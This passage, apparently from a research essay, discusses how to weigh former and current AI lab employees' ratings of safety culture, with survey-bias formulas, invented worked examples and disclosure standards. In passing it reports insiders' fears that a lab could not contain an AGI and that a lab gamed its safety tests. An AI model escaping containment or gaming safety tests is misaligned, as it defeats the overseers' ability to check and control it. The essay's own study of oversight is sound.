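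AIWI advises people not to use a work device or network. It tries to exclude impostors through its insider questions, the way it recruits people, and a later check for contradictory answers. It also says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey, although the same page promises "no metadata collection". AIWI may mean only that it doesn't record information that could identify anyone, but a nervous employee would want that explained.

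AIWI has promised a report but doesn't appear to have published any results yet. The results could show which obstacles to speaking up are common among respondents, but not what share of all lab staff face each one.

Far more people have signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public letter that employees of several AI companies published in July 2026. The letter says that AI development could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. It had 1,134 signatures on July 28, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), and more than 1,300 by early September, according to Fortune.

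The letter's signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development, and said that society "may need the option to buy time". ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) overstated this request, reporting that they had urged the government to slow AI development. Some signatories went further than the letter in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that companies and countries must coordinate to slow the race.

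The letter doesn't cover how any particular lab treats safety. Its signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who would be very unlikely to sign a complaint about their own management. Their signatures also make the letter a poor test of employees' courage, because an Anthropic employee had little to fear from signing something the chief executive had signed, and may even have felt some pressure to sign. People who didn't sign may have disagreed, been too busy or never seen it. As with the 2023 letter demanding Altman's return, the number of signatures doesn't show how staff rate their company.

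It does support one belief about safety culture in the industry. The signatories say that every company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, which is close to Jacob Coxon's account of why Anthropic stays in the race. So many senior people say this that it would be hard to dismiss as the view of a few disgruntled former employees. But executives might also like this explanation because it blames their competitors for their own speed.

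Journalists' interviews can reveal worries that staff wouldn't put their names to. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who said that the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. But reporters find sources through contacts and tips, so two dozen worried people could come from a company where most staff are worried or one where few are. The fear is also hard to score, since a lab that builds a dangerous model but doesn't release it because staff objected may have a better safety culture than one where nobody noticed the danger.

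An older set of interviews shows how long such worries have existed. For a report commissioned by the State Department and published in March 2024, the company Gladstone AI spoke to more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. Perrigo (2024), in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says*, describes some of what they said in private:

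- One person thought their lab had a lax approach to safety because it didn't want to slow its work on more powerful systems.
- Another worried that their lab couldn't contain an AGI, although it expected to build one soon.
- An expert with direct knowledge of one lab believed that it was gaming its safety tests by adjusting models to pass them.
- Many technical staff privately considered their labs' security too weak to stop a skilled attacker from stealing models.

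Gladstone didn't name the speakers or their labs, so nobody can use these interviews to compare companies or check the claims against a lab's records. The article also doesn't say how many of the 200 worked at a lab. The interviews can support little more than the claim that some insiders had serious concerns by early 2024, before most of the famous resignations.

Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, said that many of these people expected to lose influence over future decisions if they went public. Some critics therefore stay because they are worried and hope to change things from inside. A survey can still reach them, but this weakens the survivor effect only if they trust the survey enough to answer it.

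Labs may also have useful surveys of their own. Many large companies regularly ask staff whether they feel able to speak up, and an AI lab that does so could publish the results. To interpret them, outsiders would need the exact questions, the response rate, the scores for safety teams as well as the whole company, and the number of people who had left each team since the last survey. A press release saying only that 90% of staff are proud of the lab's commitment to safety would omit almost all of this information.

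### Comparing current and former staff in other industries

Researchers have compared current and former employees' ratings with what later happened to their companies, mostly using share prices. Green and colleagues used more than a million Glassdoor reviews from 2008 to 2016 to calculate how much each company's average rating changed each quarter. They then simulated buying shares in the 20% of companies whose ratings had improved most and betting against the 20% whose ratings had fallen most, holding these positions for three months.

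They also did this separately for reviews by current and former employees. The table gives the monthly return after adjusting for four common influences on share prices. The $t$-statistic, in brackets, is the estimate divided by its standard error. A value above about 2 or below about −2 is unlikely to be due to chance.

| Reviews by | Every company counts equally | Larger companies count more |
|---|---|---|
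| Current employees | 0.88% (2.91) | 0.52% (2.13) |
| Former employees | 0.28% (0.62) | −0.24% (−0.62) |

Green and colleagues found that current employees' ratings predicted stock returns but former employees' didn't. They had expected this, because current staff see how business is going before investors do.

The contrast is less certain than it looks in the table. The gap in the first column is 0.60 points a month. The $t$-statistics imply standard errors of about 0.30 and 0.45. If the two errors are independent, the gap has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.30^2 + 0.45^2}$, or about 0.54, and a $t$-statistic of only 1.1. The $t$-statistic for the gap in the second column is about 1.7. Both portfolios were exposed to the same market, so their errors are probably positively correlated, which would make the standard errors of the gaps somewhat smaller. Even so, the study is stronger evidence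 that current staff have useful information than that former staff lack it.

Share price movements are weak evidence about safety. Share prices move when investors learn something new about profits, and a lab could raise its profits by launching a model before finishing its safety tests. If it delayed the launch to finish them, its shares could fall. Much of the harm from a serious AI accident would also fall on people who own no shares in the company.

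The study's details fit this interpretation. Changes in ratings of career opportunities and senior management predicted returns best, while changes in ratings of work-life balance didn't predict them. Results for culture and values were mixed, with a clear effect only when larger companies were given more weight. The predictive power disappeared after about one quarter, as one would expect if the ratings reflected early news about sales. Someone who left last year can't provide that kind of news but may still accurately describe a culture that changes slowly.

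Safety comparisons also depend mostly on the level of a rating, such as whether one lab scores 2 and another 4. When Green and colleagues sorted companies by level instead of by change, the results were much weaker.

Current staff may rate their employer more highly partly because business is good. At the car-parts retailer AutoZone, the average employee rating rose by 0.8 stars in one quarter of 2013, while sales growth was strong and before investors had seen the results. If success has the same effect at AI labs, a lab with a popular new model could get a better safety score without having done anything to improve safety.

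*What Do Employees Know?* (Huang, Li and Markov, 2018) reports that Glassdoor reviewers' forecasts of how their company would do over the next six months predicted bad news more strongly than good news. The forecasts were also more informative when they came from a larger, more diverse and more knowledgeable group of employees. Fear evidently doesn't keep all bad news out of anonymous reviews, though news about sales is probably safer to share than news about a skipped safety test.

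Misconduct is more closely related to safety than share prices are. In *Tone at the Bottom*, the accounting researchers Campbell and Shang compared Glassdoor reviews of companies that later broke the law with reviews of similar companies that didn't, and looked for words that were more common in the first group. These words include "favoritism", "hostile", "bureaucracy" and "strict", according to Good Jobs First, which supplied data on violations. Campbell and Shang then tested whether a score based on such words could predict violations in data they hadn't used to build it.

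*Tone at the Bottom* reports in its abstract that the score predicted violations even after controlling for a company's size, industry, press coverage, past violations and star ratings. The score also predicted whistleblower complaints. It was most useful for longer-term risks, particularly at companies with little history of misconduct, where outsiders would have had few other warnings. AI labs are in a similar position because they have had few severe accidents. But the data include only violations that regulators catch, and most careless AI launches would be legal.

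The written comments added information that the star ratings lacked, which is a good reason to include an open question in any survey of lab staff. Someone might give their lab a 4 for safety and then write that managers discourage objections. Surveys of small teams need care, because colleagues may recognise a person's writing.

Campbell and Shang's summary of the study doesn't report separate results for current and former employees, so it doesn't show which group gives better warning. Glassdoor records whether each reviewer still works at the company, so a researcher with the same data could build one score from current employees' reviews and another from former employees' reviews, then test which better predicts violations. A lab's evaluators would learn more about the value of former staff from that comparison than from more studies of share prices.

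## Weighing former employees' ratings against current staff surveys

An analyst with ratings from both current and former employees first needs to know how much the two groups actually disagree. Their scores can differ even if they have the same view of the lab, because the groups answered different questions, remembered different years or worked on different teams.

### Matching the two sources

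Epidemiologists often compare studies with different weaknesses, a practice called triangulation. *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology* (Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith, 2017) sets conditions for doing it well. The studies must address the same underlying question, and the comparison must allow for differences in timing. Researchers should also name each study's main biases and, where possible, say which way each one shifts the result.

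Comparing former and current AI lab employees' ratings means giving both groups the same wording, scale and "I could not see this" option, and asking about the same half-year. *A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* recommends choosing complementary methods in advance and running them together. Existing surveys are often impossible to match. AIWI's survey, for example, lets respondents leave out their employer.

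Teams matter as much as dates. In this invented example, the number of raters is in brackets.

| | Current staff | Former staff |
|---|---|---|
| Safety team | 2.8 (8) | 2.6 (10) |
| Other teams | 3.6 (92) | 3.5 (6) |
| Everyone | 3.54 | 2.94 |

The overall gap is 0.60 points, but within each team it is only 0.1 or 0.2. Most of the gap exists because safety staff rate the lab lower and make up most of the former employees. If the former staff had the same mix of teams as the current staff, their mean would be 3.43. That figure depends heavily on six people, though, so it is safer to compare the groups team by team. Comparing former and current OpenAI staff in 2024 without matching them by team would have had the same problem with team mix, since Goldman reported that a large share of its AGI safety group had left.

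Some of the remaining disagreement may reflect changes at the lab over time. Current staff who were there during the period that former employees are rating can help measure this by rating that period too. Suppose 100 of them rate the lab 3.9 today and 3.5 for the first half of 2025, while 16 former employees rate it 2.6 for the same half-year. Of the 1.3-point gap, 0.4 comes from the improvement current staff report, and 0.9 is disagreement about the same six months.

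The 0.4 figure is only as accurate as the long-serving employees' memories. If managers keep announcing improvements, staff may also come to remember the past as worse than it was. Asking about particular launches should help with both problems.

### Combining the scores

Before combining current staff's 3.5 with former employees' 2.6, the analyst has to decide what the combined number should measure. If it should measure the average opinion of everyone who worked at the lab, each group should count in proportion to its size. With 400 current and 100 former employees, the combined rating is 0.8 × 3.5 + 0.2 × 2.6, or 3.32. If it should measure what the lab actually did when a safety test was unfinished, both groups are imperfect sources on the same events, and the more reliable group should count more.

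Reliability depends on two kinds of error. The standard error covers chance, and it shrinks as more people answer. The bias allowance covers errors such as fear or grievance, which more answers would not remove. *Statistical Data Integration in Survey Sampling* (2020) expresses total error as the variance plus the square of the bias. If source $k$ has standard error $s_k$ and bias allowance $b_k$, its weight is proportional to

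$$\frac{1}{s_k^2 + b_k^2}$$

| | Current staff | Former staff |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| Standard error | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Bias allowance | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Total variance | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Weight | 0.62 | 0.38 |

The allowances for bias here are also invented. The combined score is 3.16, with a standard deviation of 0.40, so the true value could plausibly be from about 2.4 to 3.9. If the analyst ignored bias, the survey would get 86% of the weight and the score would be 3.38 with a standard deviation of 0.09, which is falsely precise. With bias included, surveying four times as many current staff would still leave the standard deviation at 0.40.

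The allowances also make the disagreement look less surprising. With them, the gap of 0.9 is 1.1 times its standard deviation, which is unremarkable, whereas an analyst who left them out would find a gap of more than three standard deviations and might conclude that one group must be lying.

So far the calculation assumes that each source is as likely to be too high as too low. If the analyst thinks the survey is 0.3 too high and former staff are 0.4 too low, the corrected scores are 3.2 and 3.0. The combined score barely changes, to 3.12, because the corrections nearly cancel out. But former staff can also be too generous, as the research on exit interviews suggests. If their score were 0.2 too high instead, the combined score would fall to 2.90, so the direction of a bias can matter more than its exact size.

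The formula also assumes that the two groups' errors are unrelated, but current and former employees may have picked up the same beliefs about the lab or read the same alarming essay. If their biases have a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation rises from 0.40 to 0.48.

### A medical example

This way of combining evidence comes from medicine. *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis* (Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues, 2009) reanalysed eight studies of an injection given to pregnant women with Rhesus negative blood to stop them developing antibodies that could harm a later baby. Only one was a randomised trial, and several used doses or populations that differed from those British health officials cared about.

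Turner and colleagues first imagined a perfect version of each study. They called the ways the real study differed from it internal biases, such as comparing women treated in different years, and the ways it differed from the officials' question external biases, such as a higher dose. The distinction is also useful for labs. A former employee's resentment is an internal bias, while an accurate memory of 2024 has an external bias if the question is about 2026.

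Without adjustment, the injection cut the odds of developing antibodies to 0.28 times what they would otherwise have been (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.46). After adjustment, the estimate was 0.25 (0.11 to 0.56). The estimate hardly changed and the evidence still strongly favoured the injection, but the variance almost tripled.

The adjustment affected the largest and most precise study most. Allowing for just some of its biases nearly doubled its standard error, although the official guidance had relied mainly on this study and one other. A staff survey with hundreds of respondents has a similar problem, because its small standard error doesn't account for bias from fear or pride.

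### Where the allowances come from

Turner and colleagues based their allowances on the judgments of four assessors, who were the paper's own authors. For each bias, each assessor marked a range they judged twice as likely to contain the true effect as to miss it. For a lab, the question might be "If this lab deserved a 3, what average would the survey produce if fear were the only bias?" An assessor who answers "2.8 to 3.4" expects fear to raise the score by 0.1, because the middle of the range is 3.1. The uncertainty is 0.3, half the width of the range.

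Here is one invented set of answers that would produce the allowances used above.

| Cause of error | Current staff | Former staff |
|---|---|---|
| Missing people | +0.1 ± 0.20 | −0.4 ± 0.46 |
| Fear or contracts | +0.1 ± 0.30 | +0.1 ± 0.25 |
| Pride, loyalty or grievance | +0.1 ± 0.35 | −0.1 ± 0.30 |
| Total | +0.3 ± 0.50 | −0.4 ± 0.60 |

The expected errors simply add up. The uncertainties combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, provided the causes are independent.

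Some entries can draw on data. For missing people, *Statistical Data Integration in Survey Sampling* gives a formula that makes the size of the bias

$$r \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \; S$$

where $f$ is the share of people who responded, $S$ is the standard deviation of everyone's ratings, and $r$ is the correlation between a person's rating and whether they responded. If 16 of 53 leavers reply, $S$ is 1 and $r$ could easily be 0.3 in either direction, the uncertainty is about 0.46. With an 80% response rate it would be 0.15. The analyst knows $f$ and can estimate $S$, but has to guess $r$ unless a follow-up reaches some of the people who didn't reply.

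The Glassdoor study by Sockin and colleagues is a starting point for estimating how much secrecy agreements inflate ratings. It found that ratings fell by about 6%, or roughly 0.2 stars, after three states limited these agreements. The lab's own departure figures can help estimate the survivor effect, which arises because surveys of current staff leave out people who have left. No comparable data exist on how pride or grievance affects AI researchers' ratings.

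Medical researchers have far more data on bias than anyone has for AI labs, and they still need judgement. *Agreement was moderate between data-based and opinion-based assessments of biases* reports the finding in its title and notes that evidence from past trials may be only partly relevant to a new one, so experts have to adapt it. *Adjusting trial results for biases in meta‐analysis* found that experts agreed with one another much more when they had seen the data first. That is a reason to show assessors the Glassdoor figures, but it doesn't prove that their answers become more accurate, because people who have all seen the same number will tend to give similar answers even if the number is wrong.

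A simpler method is to give each type of evidence a fixed weight. *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis* describes a scheme by Spiegelhalter and Best that gives randomised trials a weight of 1, studies based on patient registries 0.5 and case series 0.2. An analyst could similarly count a former employee's rating half as much as a current employee's. But a lower weight only reduces the influence of ratings that are consistently too low. It can't correct them, and it hides the reasoning that a critic might want to challenge.

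Assessors should set the allowances before they see any scores, or they may be tempted to choose ones that produce a comfortable answer. Turner and colleagues think four or five knowledgeable assessors are enough. For politically sensitive decisions, they suggest that the interested parties approve the assessors in advance. A lab and its critics might accept a survey statistician, someone who has assessed safety culture in another industry, and people who have worked at AI labs other than the one under review.

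The analyst should then show how the result changes when the allowances change. This table repeats the calculation for the scores of 3.5 and 2.6, without shifting either score, and gives the standard deviation in brackets.

| Allowance for current staff | Former staff: 0.3 | Former staff: 0.6 | Former staff: 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.14 (0.25) | 3.33 (0.28) | 3.41 (0.30) |
| 0.5 | 2.93 (0.31) | 3.16 (0.40) | 3.29 (0.45) |
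| 0.8 | 2.77 (0.35) | 2.95 (0.51) | 3.12 (0.61) |

If a regulator treated 3 as the pass mark, the lab would pass in six of the nine cells. Anyone who claims that it clearly passed or failed is relying on a judgement about bias and should defend that judgement. Each assessor's results are worth publishing too. In the medical example, three of the four assessors estimated 0.25 or 0.26 and the fourth estimated 0.31, mostly because of a disagreement over one study.

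### Adding volunteers to a random sample

A researcher may also have ratings from former employees who answered an open call. Two hundred of these volunteers could easily outweigh 16 people from a random sample. *Bayesian Predictive Inference When Integrating a Non-probability Sample and a Probability Sample* (Nandram and Rao, 2023) deals with this by discounting one sample so that it can't dominate the other.

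If the 16 average 2.6 and the 200 volunteers average 2.1, pooling everyone gives a mean of 2.14, which is almost entirely the volunteers' opinion. Counting each volunteer as one-twentieth of a person raises the mean to 2.41, but the size of that discount is another judgement. *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* (2024) corrected its volunteer sample for bias before combining it with a random one, and found that this worked better than the random sample alone when the random sample was small. Panels of former lab staff will nearly always be small, so the volunteers' ratings are worth including, but only after they have been corrected for bias.

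### What agreement and disagreement could mean

A combined score of 3.16 could come from two groups that both gave about 3, or from one that gave 3.5 and another that gave 2.6. The analyst should compare the two groups' scores before reporting the average.

| Pattern | Possible explanations | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Both low | The lab is careless; both groups are reacting to one recent incident; both fear the technology more than they distrust the lab | Ask how many launches waited for tests, and compare answers given before and after the incident |
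| Both high | The lab is careful; contracts and shares discourage criticism in both groups; few raters saw launch decisions | Count refusals and "I could not see this" answers, then check a few launches against records |
| Former low, current high | The lab has improved; its critics have left; current staff are afraid or too loyal; leavers are aggrieved | Ask long-serving staff about the leavers' period, and compare leavers by reason for exit |
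| Former high, current low | The lab has got worse; leavers are nostalgic, own shares or can't criticise; staff are angry about something else, such as pay | Compare recent leavers with earlier ones, and leavers who are free to criticise with the rest |

Agreement between former employees and current staff is most convincing when their biases should have pushed their ratings in opposite directions. Lawlor and colleagues make this point about medical studies. If current staff have reasons to be generous and former employees have reasons to be harsh, but both give a low score, neither group's motives explain the agreement well. Two high scores are less reassuring, because contracts, friendships and shares can raise both groups' ratings.

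The closest public case to low ratings from both former employees and current staff is from autumn 2026. Jacob Coxon said that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. In November, Mills reported that several employees of frontier AI companies felt their executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. Some researchers and employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety. Because the response rate is unknown, these accounts can't establish that ratings were low in both groups.

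Fear of the technology may also explain some of the low ratings. Nolan notes that in a 2022 AI Impacts survey of machine learning researchers, the typical respondent gave a 10% chance that humanity would lose control of advanced AI, with consequences as bad as extinction. Evan Hubinger gave a similar figure after Coxon resigned. People with that view might give low marks to any lab that builds such systems, so the next check for "both low" is a question about launches.

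Interviews can help to choose between the explanations. *Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture* (Rolfsen, 2012) describes a 2010 assessment of Norway's national rail administration in which questionnaires and interviews gave different results. Rolfsen argues that questionnaires alone are not enough. At a lab, interviewing five former and five current employees about the same launch would probably reveal more than sending the questionnaire to another hundred people.

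### When not to average

Averages obscure rare, serious events. Suppose 200 employees give a lab a 4 for respecting its safety process, and one gives it a 1 because she watched managers overrule the safety team. The mean is 3.99, which is close to useless if she has emails that prove what she saw.

The 200 favourable scores are weak evidence if the people who gave them never saw the process tested. They would probably have given a 4 at a careless lab too, as long as nobody around them had objected to a launch. If such scores are equally likely at a careful lab and a careless one, collecting more of them doesn't help distinguish the two.

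Suppose managers overrule 5% of the safety team's objections at a careful lab and 50% at a careless one. If the safety team objected to two launches and managers overruled one of the objections, the probability of that outcome is 9.5% at the careful lab and 50% at the careless one. Someone who started at even odds should now be 84% confident that the lab is careless.

But the number of objections matters a great deal. If the safety team had objected to 12 launches and managers had overruled it only once, the same event would favour the careful lab by more than 100 to 1. An analyst who learns of an override needs to know how often the safety team objected and what happened the other times. Without that information, the analyst can tell that the process can fail but not how often it does.

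An override also needs to be the lab's own, so Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India, for example, should count much less against OpenAI. The lab's response matters too. A lab that discovered an override, told its staff and changed its rules may deserve a better score than one that has never looked for overrides.

Oil companies have had to reconcile this kind of evidence before. In 2004, a gas blowout occurred on Snorre A, a Norwegian platform run by Statoil (now Equinor). Its staff had taken part in a safety culture survey the year before, and Antonsen's *Assessing safety culture* uses two investigations of the blowout to test how well the survey predicted trouble. Equinor (2005) acknowledged that the Snorre organisation had not sufficiently welcomed professional objections and critical questions, and that this had weakened its safety barriers. It also noted a positive trend in safety over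 the preceding years. Averaging those good years with the blowout would have hidden the most important fact about the platform, which was how its managers treated people who objected.

The analyst should also keep the scores separate when the gap between them is too large for any reasonable allowance to explain. Turner and colleagues recommend this for assessors who genuinely disagree, and the same reasoning applies to raters.

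### Three ways to use former staff

The best argument for treating former staff as the standard is that current staff depend on the lab for their pay, their shares and their belief that their work is good. If those pressures are strong enough, giving the survey substantial weight moves the estimate towards the answer the lab would like. The formula can account for this with a larger bias allowance for the survey. Raising the allowance from 0.5 to 2 gives former staff 90% of the weight and lowers the combined score to 2.69.

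Former staff's ratings have large errors of their own. In the invented example, their total uncertainty is 0.65 points, compared with 0.51 for the survey, so the anchor would be less reliable than the measure it is meant to check. Raising the response rate from 30% to 80% would cut the bias allowance only from 0.60 to 0.42, because bias from contracts and grievances would remain. Former staff make a better anchor for narrow questions about events, such as how many launches waited for tests, if records confirm a sample of their answers.

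Supporters of combining the two groups' ratings into one indicator can point out that the groups often have opposite biases and that the combined score is more certain than either alone, with a standard deviation of 0.40 compared with 0.51 and 0.65. Combining the ratings also means nobody has to decide which group is telling the truth. However, the gain in certainty depends on guessed allowances, and a single number makes it easy to overlook a disagreement that deserves investigation. Publishing both groups' scores beside the combined one largely solves this last problem.

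Former employees' accounts can give an investigator leads, which are claims that show where to look. A lead doesn't require a roster, a response rate or a typical witness, because one person who accurately remembers one skipped test is enough. Existing testimony can also supply leads. AIWI describes the concerns in its 16 anonymous cases as, if anything, more specific about operations than those of its named whistleblowers. The OpenAI Files, a compilation described by Fortune (2025), draws on legal complaints, social media posts, press reports and open letters. Much of it had already been published, so it adds little as a measurement, but an investigator could use it as a list of claims to check.

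An investigator can't use leads to score labs, because leads are mostly about failures and come disproportionately from labs that reporters find interesting. The investigator can reduce this problem by asking every lab a question that arose at one of them, such as whether managers shortened safety tests.

### What a report should disclose

Readers can't judge a score without knowing how the researchers got it. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies, is a useful model because it has separate sections on evidence, grading and limitations, and an appendix on its survey of companies. The table lists what a report on former employees' ratings should include, using the invented panel of 16 as an example.

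| Item | What to disclose | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Roster | How many leavers the researchers found, for which period, and how many they probably missed | 53 found for January to June 2025; about 6 missed |
| Response | How many they invited and how many replied, by team where numbers allow | 53 invited, 16 replied (30%) |
| Exit reasons | Numbers in each group, merging any group smaller than five | 6 resigned over safety; 10 left for other reasons |
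| Contracts | How many said they were free to criticise, and how many questions people declined | 9 free; 7 couldn't or wouldn't say |
| Conflicts | Raters' shares and present employers; the researchers' funding and ties to any lab | 10 own shares in the lab; a charity paid for the study |
| Bias allowances | Who set them, when, and the results across a range | Four assessors, before seeing any scores |
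| Company reply | What the lab saw, how long it had, and its full answer | Draft sent 21 days before publication; reply attached |

Raters will inevitably have conflicts of interest, but the researchers should have as few as possible. They could borrow the definition of independence in the EU's voluntary code for developers of general-purpose AI. Its safety chapter, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, counts outsiders as independent only if they have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. Labs that sign the chapter also commit to promoting a "healthy risk culture", so they have some reason to cooperate with a study that tries to measure it.

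The report should name any company that doesn't cooperate, so that readers can allow for having less inside information about it. Fortune (2025), for example, reported that Meta was now the only one of the five American companies that didn't answer the *AI Safety Index* survey. A refusal doesn't prove that a company has a bad culture, since it may simply dislike the organisation asking.

When a company replies, the researchers should print the reply in full and mark which parts anyone can check. In Anthropic's answer to Mills, for example, a spokesperson promised that the company might hold back "even when it costs us", but also pointed to something that had already happened, a delay in pretraining a recent model for security work. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Researchers could ask both companies for the original and revised dates and add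 any they receive to the report.
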